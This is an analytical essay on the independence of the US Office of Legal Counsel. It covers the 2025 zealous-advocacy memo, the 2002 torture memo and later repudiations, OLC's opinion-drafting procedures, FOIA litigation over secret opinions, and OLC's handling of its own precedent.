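Some scholars think OLC should not resist in this way. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have described the office as "Keeper of the Presidential Fig Leaf", whose job is to supply a legal justification for the president's important policies. If it declines, the president may treat it as just another adviser. Morrison notes that, on this view, Goldsmith, Comey and Ashcroft should have approved the program. He replies that presidents benefit from an office that can refuse them, because its approval then carries weight with Congress, the press and the courts. Its approval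 carries that weight only if presidents usually accept its answers. Morrison was writing just after Obama had preferred other lawyers' advice on Libya, and he warned that if presidents did this routinely, OLC would start tilting its opinions so that its clients kept asking for them. The threat of being bypassed can therefore damage the office's judgment too, even if nobody is fired or given an order.

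### Zealous advocacy and the early orders of 2025

In *General Policy Regarding Zealous Advocacy on Behalf of the United States*, a memo sent to every Justice Department employee on February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that the president sets the interests and overall policy of the United States and that the department's lawyers must zealously defend them. Under the memo, lawyers may not substitute "personal political views or judgments" for those that won the election. A lawyer who for such reasons refuses to sign a brief, appear in court or make a good-faith argument, or who "otherwise delays or impedes" the department's mission, faces discipline and possibly dismissal.

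The memo applies to OLC's lawyers too, but Bondi's specific examples all come from litigation. An OLC lawyer who honestly concludes that a plan is illegal is not obviously acting on political views. But the lawyer's superiors decide whether the objection was legal or political, and they may want the plan to go ahead. A second Justice Department memo issued the same day, *Restoring the Integrity and Credibility of the Department of Justice* (2025), called for staff who were "ready and willing" to carry out the elected president's agenda.

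*Do or Be Dismissed* (Pierga 2026) describes how the department enforced the zealous-advocacy policy. In April 2025 it fired Erez Reuveni, a senior immigration lawyer, after he conceded to a federal judge that the government had mistakenly deported Abrego Garcia to a Salvadoran prison. Bondi said Reuveni had argued against the Homeland Security and State Departments. But lawyers owe courts a duty of candor, which limits zealous advocacy even in litigation. The case of Liz Oyer, the department's pardon attorney, is closer to advice. She says she received notice of her dismissal hours after declining to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's gun rights, and she has sued. Whether to recommend this was at least partly a question of policy, but an OLC lawyer who heard her account might reasonably hesitate to object to something the president's friends wanted.

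In *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, Goldsmith argues that zealous advocacy generally makes sense for the Justice Department's litigators but is dangerous if it governs legal advice at the start of the policy process. At that stage the lawyer is supposed to find out whether the action is lawful, and often no opponent or judge will test the answer. Goldsmith accepts that executive lawyers interpret the law in ways that favor presidential power, so his argument does not require OLC to be neutral. It requires only that some difference remain between what the president wants and what his lawyers think the law allows.

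Goldsmith thought the White House was also cutting OLC out. Besides the flaws in the early executive orders, he pointed to a briefing by Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary. Leavitt said the White House Counsel had approved a freeze on federal spending, which the administration later withdrew. OLC would normally have reviewed the freeze, and Goldsmith thought it would have disapproved. Leavitt also said the Counsel's office had found that the president had authority to fire several inspectors general. Several people told Goldsmith the White House had sidelined OLC more generally. He doubted that the Counsel and a handful of lawyers could seriously analyze dozens of controversial measures. In April, according to *Trump Sidelines DOJ Legal Office* (2025), OLC had still "largely been sidelined", which let the president act faster but caused growing problems for the department's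 lawyers.

None of this shows exactly which orders OLC saw, but the reports suggest how the memo and the bypassing of OLC could reinforce each other. If OLC never reviews an order, nobody there can fix its legal problems in advance, and the department's litigators must defend it zealously or risk their jobs. Pierga reports that 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the branch that defends the president's policies in court had left by July 2025.

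### The administration's case

Trump's advisers thought that lawyers in his first term had made decisions that belonged to the president. Russell Vought, who became his budget director, complained in 2023 about lawyers who "come in and say it's not legal, you can't do that". Mark Paoletta, Vought's general counsel, said that too many lawyers had disagreed with Trump and tried to thwart him. Goldsmith notes that both men meant Trump's own appointees in the White House and the Justice Department, not career lawyers.

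There is a serious argument for giving the president the last word on legal questions within the executive branch. Voters choose a president and can vote against him or his party, but they have no such power over an OLC lawyer. Because the law is often unclear, a lawyer who dislikes a policy can usually find a legal objection to it and may sincerely believe that the objection is about law. (Bauer raised a similar problem about the "best view".) Somebody has to have the last word, and Article II seems to give it to the president, since the Constitution vests the executive power in him and does not mention OLC. His critics largely concede this. Goldsmith writes that the president's role as chief interpreter has a long pedigree and much support in recent Supreme Court decisions. Morrison says it would be "perfectly constitutional" for a president to treat OLC's view as one among several. Trump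 claimed this authority in Executive Order 14215.

This is a good argument about who decides, but it gives the president no reason to decide without frank advice. Goldsmith compares the president with the courts. The Constitution gives courts the judicial power, but nobody would think they were using it properly if they decided cases without regard to the law. A president whose lawyers tell him a plan is illegal can still overrule them and take responsibility for the decision, but if they tell him only what he wants to hear, he cannot know about the legal problem.

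The complaints also mix lawyers' policy objections with their legal ones. Elected officials have good reason to resent lawyers who block a policy because they dislike it. But the lawyers Vought described were telling officials that something was illegal. Some may have been wrong, but an administration can ask for a second opinion or correct a mistaken one without asking its lawyers for advocacy instead.

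People can believe in a strong presidency and still support an internal legal check. Theodore Olson, who ran OLC under President Reagan, wrote in a 1982 opinion that the attorney general should provide "a degree of independence from partisanship". He also called for a check on the administration's "partisan and policy impulses" in the opinion, which is summarized in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Role of the Attorney General in the Government*.

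### OLC in late 2026

By 2026 the White House was consulting OLC again, so the office had regained at least some of its access. In April it advised the president's counsel that a law on presidential records was unconstitutional, as Lawfare reported. In August it concluded that executive privilege can cover the president's communications with outside advisers, according to CBS News' *DOJ legal office says Trump's outside advisers can be shielded*. The renewed consultation does not show whether OLC's judgment was independent, because a White House may also consult an office more often once it expects to like the answers.

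Both the attorney general and the head of OLC had strong ties to the president or something to gain from him. The Senate confirmed Todd Blanche, Trump's former criminal defense lawyer, as attorney general days before the August opinion, Common Dreams reported. In November, Trump moved to nominate Gaiser, the head of OLC, for a judgeship.

A promotion can affect independence of position as much as the threat of dismissal can. Ackerman worries about this because of Jay Bybee, who ran OLC in 2002 and signed the torture memo. At his confirmation hearing for an appeals court seat, Bybee cited executive privilege and declined to answer senators' questions about his national security work. The Senate confirmed him in March 2003, and the memo became public in June 2004. Gaiser's nomination does not show that he slanted his advice, but it could give senators a chance to demand secret memos on the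 administration's military operations before they vote, as Raw Story points out. Those memos would be better evidence about his advice than his career is.

### Would a tribunal do better?

Ackerman wants to replace custom with law. In *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010), he proposed a Supreme Executive Tribunal of nine judges, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for staggered twelve-year terms. OLC would continue to advise the president but would have to defend its opinions before the judges in written briefs and oral argument.

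The design addresses each kind of independence. White House officials could not telephone the judges, and the judges would not defer to the sitting president's constitutional views. Long terms would protect the judges' position. A substantial number of members of Congress could bring a claim that the president was violating a statute, so the president could not keep every awkward question from the tribunal by declining to ask it.

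Morrison attacked Ackerman's proposed tribunal in a long review. Wittes (2011), in *Trevor Morrison on Bruce Ackerman*, found the review "rather devastating" and quoted its charge that the book was "unwarranted alarmism". Morrison thought OLC had a long record of principled advice, that the torture memo was an exception, and that Ackerman had ignored the drawbacks of such a large change. He also doubted that Congress could let an executive office bind the president. Ackerman answered that the president would still have the final say. Morrison replied that the tribunal would then have no more authority than OLC and none of its decades of tradition, so a president who did not respect OLC would probably not respect the tribunal either.

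Ackerman's best answer is that defying the tribunal would be riskier than ignoring OLC. Officials who follow presidential orders normally have immunity, but they could not count on it after the tribunal ruled against the president. Some might hesitate, and a public standoff would alert voters and perhaps make it easier for the Supreme Court to step in. Margulies (2012), in *Reforming Lawyers into Irrelevance*, thinks a president can simply leave a cumbersome court-like body unused, and that lawyers who give too little weight to the president's interests risk being excluded from his decisions. The right of members of Congress to bring claims partly answers this objection, but only when they know what the president is doing.

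Events since 2025 count against Morrison's view. He expected publicity to protect OLC's role, because a White House that relied on its own counsel would face many questions about what OLC had said. In 2025 the press secretary volunteered that the White House Counsel had approved the spending freeze, and the reported bypassing of OLC continued for months. OLC's later return may mean that the incentives Morrison described work slowly, but it may also mean that the White House had become confident of the answers OLC would give.

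The tribunal would also have problems under such a president. Congress would have to create it, probably over his veto. Trump has claimed "sole and exclusive authority over the executive branch" in an executive order, so he might well claim the power to remove the tribunal's judges too. Secret programs would be even harder to challenge there. Few members of Congress knew about Stellar Wind in 2004, perhaps too few to bring a claim.

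## The written rules for preparing opinions

Ackerman wanted judges to check OLC's opinions. Some former OLC lawyers had proposed a more modest remedy, written rules for preparing the opinions, and OLC later adopted its own. Both sets of rules came after the August 2002 torture memo leaked, and the memo's mistakes help explain what the rules are for.

### The August 2002 memo

Alberto Gonzales, then White House Counsel, asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) how the federal law against torture applied to interrogations outside the United States. The law makes it a crime for someone with official authority to do anything "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a person in custody. Jay Bybee signed OLC's answer, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002). He interpreted the law to mean that physical pain amounted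 to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

Congress had not defined "severe", so OLC's lawyers looked for "severe pain" elsewhere in federal law. They found it in statutes on health benefits, which list severe pain among the symptoms of a medical emergency, meaning a condition that could seriously damage the patient's health if not treated immediately. The lawyers admitted that these statutes dealt with "a substantially different subject", but still based their threshold on them. The inference is weak because severe pain can warn of organ failure without being as bad as the pain of organ failure, and some patients with severe pain have no dangerous condition.

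The memo's last two parts concerned interrogation methods that might violate the law even on this narrow reading. Bybee concluded that prosecuting an interrogator might unconstitutionally interfere with the president's power as commander in chief, and that an interrogator might be able to plead necessity or self-defense.

OLC withdrew the memo in June 2004, after the leak. On December 30, Daniel Levin, then the office's acting head, signed OLC's replacement, *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004). He rejected the comparison with organ failure and concluded that the law also covers severe physical suffering distinct from pain. He left out the parts on presidential power and criminal defenses as "unnecessary" because President Bush had directed American personnel not to engage in torture. But Levin wrote in a footnote that OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment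 of detainees and did not believe that any of their conclusions would change.

Levin did not say whether the claim about presidential power was wrong. Steven Bradbury, who ran the office after him, told senators in October 2005 that he disagreed with it. OLC formally repudiated it only in January 2009, days before Bush left office, in *Status of Certain Opinions Issued in the Aftermath of the Terrorist Attacks* (2009), which Bradbury signed. It covers nine opinions from 2001 to 2003. Bradbury wrote that OLC's claims that Congress could not pass any law on the detention or interrogation of enemy fighters were "not sustainable". The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, make rules about captures in war, and punish offenses against the law of nations.

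Dawn Johnsen, one of the nineteen former OLC lawyers who wrote the 2004 Principles, had made a similar criticism in *All the President's Lawyers* (2007). She pointed out that the torture memo ignored Congress's war powers entirely. It also did not cite *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. Robert Jackson, by then a justice, wrote a famous opinion in that case on Congress's authority to limit the president. A lawyer could perhaps have argued that *Youngstown* did not apply to interrogation, but omitting the case hid from readers that the point was open to dispute.

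Bradbury's 2009 memorandum offers a partial explanation for these failures. OLC's lawyers were working on new and complex questions under "extraordinary time pressure" while officials feared another attack. Several opinions, which he did not identify, discussed broad legal issues in general terms, although OLC preferred to address specific proposals. He added that he did not mean to suggest that the lawyers had violated professional standards.

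### The former lawyers' proposal

The nineteen published *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* on December 21, 2004, nine days before Levin signed the replacement opinion. All of them had worked at OLC under President Clinton, but Johnsen reports that three of President Bush's nominees also told senators in 2005 that they generally agreed with the document. Two of the three were Gonzales, who had asked for the torture memo, and Bradbury.

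The first of the ten 2004 Principles sets the best-view standard, and several of the others deal with procedure. They call for specific written requests, consultation with every affected agency, review by at least two deputies, and prompt publication unless there are strong reasons against it.

Johnsen argues that these routines help lawyers keep to the best-view standard under pressure. Law schools teach that courts are the neutral interpreters of the law, and many government lawyers properly work as advocates, so a new OLC lawyer may not find it natural to judge a president's plan impartially. Procedure also matters because nobody can see whether a lawyer sincerely looked for the best view of the law, and the routines give colleagues something they can check, such as whether a second deputy read the draft.

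### From request to signed opinion

In May 2005, Bradbury set out OLC's procedures for preparing opinions in *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (the 2005 memo). Barron replaced it with the 2010 memo. Most of the steps are the same in both, and neither document mentions the torture memo.

Suppose the Interior Department wants to close a road through a national park, and an old statute may require the road to stay open. Under the 2010 memo, a deputy and an attorney-adviser first read the statute, the leading cases and OLC's past opinions, and decide whether the question needs a signed opinion. The question should be "focused and concrete". "May we close this road?" would qualify, but "What are our powers over roads?" is too broad, because a lawyer who answers it cannot foresee everything officials will do with the answer. There must also be a practical need for the opinion. If the department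 is likely to drop the plan, OLC should not write one, because an unnecessary opinion can still mislead the next person who relies on it. The torture memo's discussion of presidential power is an example of unnecessary advice, because Levin could remove it and still answer the question about the statute.

OLC also avoids ruling on past conduct. If the department had already closed the road, its officials would want a defense, and the nineteen former lawyers warned of strong pressure to turn advice after the fact into advocacy. The 2010 memo makes an exception for opinions that record earlier advice, which are sometimes unavoidable. But the lawyer who writes one knows what the government went on to do, and an outside reader cannot check whether the written reasons match those given at the time.

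OLC also generally avoids questions likely to come up in pending or imminent lawsuits involving the United States. Barron gave no detailed reason for this restriction. If OLC answered such a question, it might contradict the government's position in court or shape its opinion to support that position.

If the question passes these tests, OLC asks the department for a detailed memorandum with its own legal analysis. When two agencies disagree, each writes a memorandum and receives the other's so that it can reply. OLC may also consult other agencies with relevant expertise, but it needs the department's consent before showing them the request. These steps guard against factual mistakes and against hearing only one side.

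Under the 2010 memo, the White House Counsel and the Justice Department's senior leaders do not have to provide a detailed analysis when they request an opinion. This is a serious gap, because Gonzales was White House Counsel when he asked about interrogation. The 2005 memo had the same exception, but it also told OLC to consult the State Department on treaties and, usually, the Justice Department's Criminal Division on criminal statutes. The torture question involved both a treaty and a criminal statute. Levin's replacement opinion records that the Criminal Division reviewed the opinion and agreed with it. Barron's 2010 memo still called for consulting experts but dropped these examples.

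The deputy and the attorney-adviser then plan the research and write an early draft, partly to find gaps in the analysis. They must address all reasonable counterarguments, including any that no agency has raised. A lawyer who followed this rule in 2002 would have had to discuss *Youngstown* even if nobody at the White House had mentioned it. In disputes between agencies, OLC avoids calling one side the winner, which may make it easier for the other side to accept the answer.

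Under a rule Barron added in 2010, lawyers who lack time for proper research should ask for more and, if they cannot get it, tell the client that the advice is hurried. The lawyers of 2002 would still have been rushed under this rule, but the officials they advised would have known to treat the advice with caution. Bradbury did not describe that time pressure in a formal memorandum until 2009.

Next, a second deputy reviews the draft, along with the key cases and the agencies' memoranda. The head of the office and usually other deputies then read it. The second deputy has not spent weeks building the argument and may notice a weakness that the drafters no longer see. Review is less likely to catch an error that the whole leadership shares, which is a risk because the same president usually chose all of them, directly or indirectly.

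Finally, paralegals check every citation, and the two deputies and the attorney-adviser sign a control sheet, which records who approved the opinion. OLC keeps a file with the request, the agencies' memoranda and any obscure sources, so that a later lawyer can reconstruct how the office reached its answer. Only unclassified opinions go into a searchable database, which makes it easier for OLC's own lawyers to miss a classified one, as Lederman missed the torture memo.

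The lawyers who worked on the opinion then recommend whether to publish it. A committee that includes at least one career lawyer considers their recommendation, asks the agencies concerned whether they object, and makes the final decision. Publication lets outsiders find errors and lets Congress respond by changing the law. But under the 2010 memo OLC can withhold an opinion to protect national security, law enforcement or confidential advice. For example, if the Interior Department gave up its plan because OLC found it illegal, OLC would probably keep the opinion private, because officials might otherwise stop asking for advice early, when they can still change their plans.

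### What changed between 2005 and 2010

The two memos differ most in how they treat constitutional interpretation, drafts and publication.

Barron's memo dropped the instruction in Bradbury's memo to focus mainly on the Constitution's original meaning. The change probably matters less for presidential power than for individual rights, because both memos give special weight to historical practice and precedent on questions of presidential authority.

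Original meaning does not always favor the president either. The torture-era lawyers had read Congress's power over "captures" as covering only property, such as enemy ships. In 2009 Bradbury argued that it probably covered prisoners too, citing Revolutionary War laws and Alexander Hamilton's writings.

The change in how OLC handles drafts is more practical. Under the 2005 memo, OLC generally sent drafts for comment to the offices of the attorney general and the deputy attorney general, and in most cases to the agency that had asked the question. It sometimes sent the White House Counsel a copy. The agency saw the draft mainly so that it could catch factual mistakes, but an official who sees that OLC plans to say no can also start arguing before OLC has committed itself. Under Barron's 2010 memo, OLC does not ordinarily circulate drafts outside the office, a practice he linked to its independent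 judgment.

He allowed exceptions. OLC may still share part of a draft, or occasionally all of it, to check facts and legal points. It also keeps the attorney general's office and the White House Counsel informed about its work, so they may learn what an opinion is likely to conclude without seeing a draft. The 2010 memo does not require anyone to record these conversations, so it would not have stopped Kagan's phone calls to Dellinger.

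Bradbury started from the view that most OLC opinions are confidential advice. OLC would publish those of wider interest if publication was consistent with the executive branch's "legitimate confidentiality interests", which he considered "especially great" for opinions on the president's constitutional powers, including his powers as commander in chief. Barron instead set a presumption that OLC should publish its significant opinions "fully and promptly". He thought publication especially important when OLC decides that a statute is unconstitutional and the executive branch acts on that view.

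An opinion that the commander in chief may ignore a statute belongs in both of these categories. Such an opinion went from being among those OLC had most reason to keep secret in 2005 to being among those it had most reason to publish in 2010. OLC could still keep it secret, but only by relying on Barron's exception for national security.

Christopher Schroeder, another of the nineteen, added a short note to the 2010 memo in June 2022, when he ran OLC. Congress had amended the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 2016 so that agencies may withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the act protects, or if another law forbids its release. Schroeder wrote that OLC complied with this rule and promised that it would "maximize its efforts" to post opinions online before anyone asked for them, as guidelines from Attorney General Merrick Garland required. A later attorney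 general can replace those guidelines, as Garland had replaced Holder's.

The 2010 memo still appears to be in force. In October 2025 a federal appeals court treated it as the "ordinary process" of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a description the Justice Department had accepted in the case. In November 2026 OLC's home page listed new opinions up to November 5 but no new memo on best practices.

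### Who enforces the rules

No one outside the executive branch can make OLC follow these procedures. The 2010 memo contains instructions from an acting head of the office to its staff, and a later head can change them in the same way. Much of the memo also describes only what OLC "generally" or "ordinarily" does. If OLC skipped the second deputy's review, the agency would probably never find out, because the control sheet stays in OLC's files.

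The Justice Department can investigate its own lawyers, but the torture memo shows that an investigation may have little effect. The department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that Yoo and Bybee had not exercised independent judgment or given thorough, objective and candid advice, according to *Office of Legal Counsel Publishes New Secret Law Opinions* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. In 2010 David Margolis, a senior career official, declined to adopt the office's finding of professional misconduct, though he thought both men had shown poor judgment. By then Bybee had been a federal judge for about seven years.

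The detailed procedures also apply only to formal opinions, so the 2010 memo does not require a second deputy, a written submission or a cite-check for advice given by email or telephone. Barron's general principles, including candor and the warning about hurried work, do cover all of OLC's advice, and he widened the memo's subject from opinions to "controlling" advice. The former OLC lawyers had wanted at least two deputies to clear ordinary advice of every kind. OLC's view in May 2011 that the Libya air strikes could not continue past the deadline was informal, so the procedures did not apply to one of the most important questions the office faced under Obama.

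This makes practical sense because officials may need an answer the same afternoon, and they would ask someone else if every answer took weeks. But OLC's lawyers are often under the most pressure when questions are most urgent, which is also when they may have the least procedure to protect them.

### Lawsuits over secret opinions

Outsiders have used FOIA to seek the opinions. The act requires agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Its "reading-room" provision also requires them to post certain documents without waiting for a request, including final opinions in the adjudication of cases and interpretations of law that the agency has adopted.

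The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked for a copy of an OLC opinion about how the FBI had gathered information. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that OLC could withhold the opinion as part of the government's internal deliberations, because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own policy. A watchdog group then sought all of OLC's formal opinions under the reading-room provision, and lost in the same court in 2019.

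Campaign for Accountability, which had sued in 2016, narrowed its claim to opinions that settled disputes between agencies, affected private people's rights, or explained what a statute required an agency to do. In April 2024 a trial judge ordered OLC to disclose the opinions that settled disputes between agencies. The Columbia Journalism Review reported an estimate that these are about a quarter of the opinions OLC writes for agencies outside the Justice Department.

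The appeals court reversed that order on October 17, 2025. Judge Florence Pan (2025), in *Campaign for Accountability v. United States Department of Justice*, reasoned that OLC advises agencies and does not order them to act, so it does not adjudicate cases. Her example was the 1997 opinion on the Clean Air Act, which allowed EPA to fine other agencies but did not require it to. She also held that an agency adopts an OLC opinion only when it acts on the opinion, so a promise in advance to follow OLC's answer does not count as adoption.

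Pan drew some of her evidence from the 2010 memo. She noted that adjudication applies the law to past conduct, which OLC avoids ruling on. OLC also suggests lawful alternatives, which leaves the agency with choices to make. Two rules meant to improve OLC's advice thus helped the government keep it secret.

Her reasoning works better for opinions that permit something than for those that forbid it. EPA could read the 1997 opinion and still decide not to fine anyone. But an agency that learns it may not do something complies by doing nothing, and it is hard to see what further step would count as adopting the opinion. The court left open whether an agency might adopt a particular opinion in practice, but to prove that, a requester would need to know how the agency had used an opinion the requester has probably never seen.

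Settlements have led OLC to disclose more of its opinions. In August 2019 the Knight First Amendment Institute sued for opinions more than 25 years old, on behalf of itself, Campaign for Accountability and five scholars. The case settled in August 2021, according to the Knight Institute's *Francis v. DOJ*. Just Security's *Inching Toward a More Transparent Office of Legal Counsel* reports that OLC released 230 more opinions, along with indexes of its unclassified opinions from 1945 to early 1994. A separate suit by POGO led to a fuller index for 1998 to 2019. Most of the opinions on these indexes were still unpublished when the article appeared, but the indexes are useful because people can request an opinion by name only if they know it exists.

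Suits against the office continue. In May 2026 the government asked a judge in New York to rule for it without a trial in one such case, in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights brought the case against OLC and three departments.

### How many opinions stay secret

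Nobody outside the government knows what share of OLC opinions is unpublished. In 2008 Paul Colborn, the OLC official in charge of FOIA requests, declared that most of the office's memoranda remained confidential, as quoted in POGO's *Justice Department's Secret Law Still Prevalent, Documents Show*. First Branch Forecast's *39% of Office of Legal Counsel Opinions Kept from the Public* (2012) gave a lower estimate of 39 percent. The publication rate varied widely from one presidential term to the next.

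| Period | Opinions counted | Published online |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, first term (as of January 2005) | 187 | 20 (11%) |
| Bush, second term | 98 | 54 (55%) |
| Obama, to March 2012 | 63 | 40 (63%) |

These figures are difficult to compare. OLC often publishes opinions late, so a count taken on the last day of a term will miss some that appear afterward. The rate had already risen under Bush, well before Barron wrote the presumption of publication into the 2010 memo, so the memo cannot explain most of the increase. The real share of secret opinions is probably higher than these estimates, because the lists OLC gave requesters in those years left out classified opinions. In 2013 the Justice Department would not tell a HuffPost reporter how many classified opinions OLC had issued under Obama. OLC has since released an index of classified opinions from 1974 to 2021, available through the Knight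 Institute's *OLC Opinions*, but the index omits opinions classified above Top Secret.

A change of president can get opinions released faster than a lawsuit can. In March 2009, weeks after Obama took office, the Department of Justice released nine documents from the Bush administration, including seven previously undisclosed opinions.

Recent delays in publishing opinions have ranged from a day to more than four years. The Office of Legal Counsel posted its April 2026 opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional the day after signing it, as Barron had wanted for opinions of that kind. It took three weeks to publish its December 2025 opinion on the military operation in Venezuela and redacted parts of the text, as Executive Functions reported. It did not publish its August 2020 opinion on using emails hacked by a foreign adversary until around the start of 2025.

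## How the office treats its own past opinions

An OLC opinion stays in force after the lawyers who signed it have left. Officials may rely on it for decades, so OLC needs a way to handle an old opinion that its current lawyers think is wrong. Courts use stare decisis, the practice of following past decisions even when judges might now decide the question differently. OLC has its own version, although no statute requires it.

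### What the memos require

The 2005 and 2010 memos both give "great weight" to the past opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) and of attorneys general. Under both, OLC should not "lightly depart" from those opinions, particularly when one directly decides the question. In the 2005 memo, Bradbury told OLC's lawyers to "consider and apply" past opinions. In the 2010 memo, Barron dropped "apply" and added that OLC may reconsider and withdraw past decisions "in appropriate cases and through appropriate processes".

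Barron did not define an appropriate case or an appropriate process, so a lawyer reading the memo cannot tell whether an old opinion has to be clearly wrong or only probably wrong, or whether OLC must warn the agencies that rely on it. Without a fixed process, OLC can also abandon an opinion without telling anyone. In January 2009, OLC disowned several of its post-September 11 claims, which it had not relied on since 2003. Between 2003 and 2009, an official who found one of those opinions had no reliable way of knowing that OLC no longer believed it.

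### Old opinions as evidence

OLC's lawyers must state their best view of the law and also give great weight to the office's past opinions. The two duties are compatible if the lawyers treat a past opinion as evidence of what the law is.

Suppose an attorney-adviser reads a statute and thinks it 60 percent likely that it allows a plan. She then finds a careful 1985 OLC opinion concluding that it does not. Suppose also that opinions of this quality are right 70 percent of the time, and that the 1985 lawyers reached their answer independently of anything she is relying on. Her odds that the statute allows the plan were 60 to 40. Multiplying them by 30 to 70 gives 18 to 28, or about a 39 percent chance, so her own best judgment should now be to follow the 1985 opinion.

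If she had started out 90 percent sure, the old opinion would have lowered her confidence only to about 79 percent, and she would still think OLC was wrong in 1985. The two norms would then conflict, because the best-view standard would require her to say that the plan is lawful, while strict stare decisis would require her to follow the old opinion.

A long line of opinions can be much stronger evidence than one. If someone is 90 percent confident that a plan is lawful, three independent opinions against it would lower that confidence to about 41 percent. But if the second and third lawyers simply cited the first, they added almost nothing, and confidence should stay near the 79 percent that the first opinion alone would justify.

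This problem came up in a 2014 Supreme Court case about recess appointments, which let a president fill a post without the Senate's approval while the Senate is away. The Court had to decide whether presidents could make them during breaks in the middle of a session. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, noted that legal advisers had almost unanimously said yes, including in memoranda for Eisenhower and for every president since Carter. Blackman (2014), in *The Value of OLC Opinions That Cite Precedent*, quotes a separate opinion's reply that no presidential adviser had approved the practice before 1921 and that later approvals "rested more on precedent than on independent examination". Blackman adds that, at least outside constitutional law, a court decision still has force as precedent even if many later courts cite it without further thought, a view that makes sense only if precedent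 is more than evidence.

The memos do not resolve the conflict. "Great weight" fits with treating past opinions as evidence, while "not lightly depart" suggests that OLC should sometimes keep an opinion it believes is mistaken. That depends on whether the usual reasons for keeping a mistaken decision apply to an office that is not a court.

### Reasons to keep a mistaken opinion

Agencies that apply the same statute need the same answer, which is a good reason to have one office settle the question. A new opinion can meet that need as well as an old one, but following precedent also keeps the answers consistent over time. This lets agencies plan and saves OLC from researching every question afresh.

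Agencies also write regulations, sign contracts and hire people based on an opinion. Courts worry a great deal about this reliance, partly because a new ruling often applies to things people have already done. OLC mostly advises on future conduct, so it can change its answer without condemning what officials did under the old one. Reliance is therefore a reason to give agencies notice and time to adjust, but it seldom justifies keeping a wrong answer indefinitely. It matters even less when the opinion is secret, because outsiders cannot have relied on it.

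Credibility is a better reason to follow past opinions. John Dehn, who spent almost thirteen years as an Army lawyer, thinks a legal office loses its clients' trust if its advice changes whenever its staff does. In *Institutional Advocacy, Constitutional Obligations, and Professional Responsibilities* (2010), he says the Army offices he knew kept files of past opinions and treated them as authoritative but not necessarily binding. A lawyer who wanted to abandon one usually had to show only that it contained a legal error, though a more senior lawyer had to approve any significant change. If Dehn's experience is typical, an office can stay credible without strict stare decisis. Defending an opinion that nearly everyone thinks is wrong can also damage an office's credibility.

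The best reason for OLC to follow its past opinions is probably that precedent helps its lawyers resist pressure. An OLC lawyer who has to refuse the White House is in a stronger position if she can show that the office also refused earlier presidents, including ones from the president's own party. Something like this happened over Libya in 2011, when OLC's 1980 opinion made it hard for Obama's lawyers to challenge the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit itself.

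This protection works only when the precedent is restrictive. If OLC approved a similar plan for the last president, the lawyer needs an extra reason to refuse the current president's plan. Morrison argues that stare decisis "cuts both ways", because it preserves both the president's powers and the limits on them. Dehn replies that in practice "only one side of the knife is sharpened".

The way questions reach OLC makes Dehn's reply more persuasive. The office answers requests, and officials rarely ask it to reconsider an opinion that lets them do what they want. Suppose OLC has ten opinions that allow something and ten that forbid something, and two in each group are wrong. Officials ask it to reconsider all ten restrictive opinions. OLC's lawyers review them in good faith and reverse only the two that are wrong. OLC now has twelve permissive opinions and eight restrictive ones, and both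 remaining mistakes favor the executive branch.

### Morrison and Dehn

Dehn thinks this kind of tilt is a strong reason for OLC not to practice stare decisis at all. He quotes Goldsmith's observation that OLC lawyers and attorneys general of both parties have claimed more presidential power than the Supreme Court has approved or Congress generally accepts. If each generation of lawyers follows the last and adds a little, the claims grow. Berman worries similarly about OLC's opinions on the separation of powers.

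Morrison, by contrast, argues that OLC owes special deference to its past opinions on presidential power, according to Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010). Courts sometimes decide what the Constitution allows a president to do by looking at what presidents have long done. OLC's opinions shape that practice, so on Morrison's account they become part of the law.

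Dehn finds this slightly circular, since OLC would be following its old opinions because following them had helped to make them law. He also points out that in the 1952 steel seizure case, Justice Frankfurter gave weight to a long practice that presidents had followed openly, with Congress's knowledge and without challenge. A secret OLC opinion cannot meet that test. Morrison partly agrees, because he thinks claims of presidential power that the executive hides from Congress escape the checks Congress is supposed to provide. His argument for special deference is therefore strongest for published opinions that Congress had a real chance to contest, and weak for classified ones.

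Dehn's other main argument rests on the individual lawyer's duties. Every federal officer swears to support the Constitution, not a department or predecessors. Government lawyers also have a professional duty to give candid and independent advice. Dehn compares OLC's lawyers to a company's lawyers, who work for the company, not the executives who ask them questions. He concludes that OLC should give past opinions due consideration but state its own best view. A good-faith finding of simple legal error might be enough to overrule an opinion, and might even require OLC to overrule it.

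Judges also swear an oath, yet they follow precedents they think are wrong. Dehn answers this objection by noting that judicial opinions are nearly always public and come out of a contest between two sides, which should catch many mistakes. OLC's opinions often have neither safeguard. He is right about the difference, but the missing safeguards also make OLC's new opinions less trustworthy. A lawyer who reverses an old opinion in secret, with nobody arguing to keep it, may be replacing a sound answer with a worse one.

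Dehn admits that he and Morrison may differ little in practice. Both would let OLC abandon some old opinions and want it to explain its reasons. They differ mainly on how wrong an opinion has to be before OLC abandons it. For most questions Dehn's threshold seems closer to the best-view standard, because a president who asks what the law requires learns little from an answer his lawyers no longer believe. OLC's need to resist pressure is a reason for it to reverse opinions slowly, publicly and with full argument.

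### When a new president disagrees

Morrison thinks OLC can be justified in reversing a past opinion when voters elect a president who reads the Constitution differently from the last one. As Dehn summarizes his position, a new president's different approach may be a sufficient reason to abandon precedent if OLC discloses the change publicly, but a new OLC head's different approach is not. OLC must also exercise its own judgment rather than simply do as it is told.

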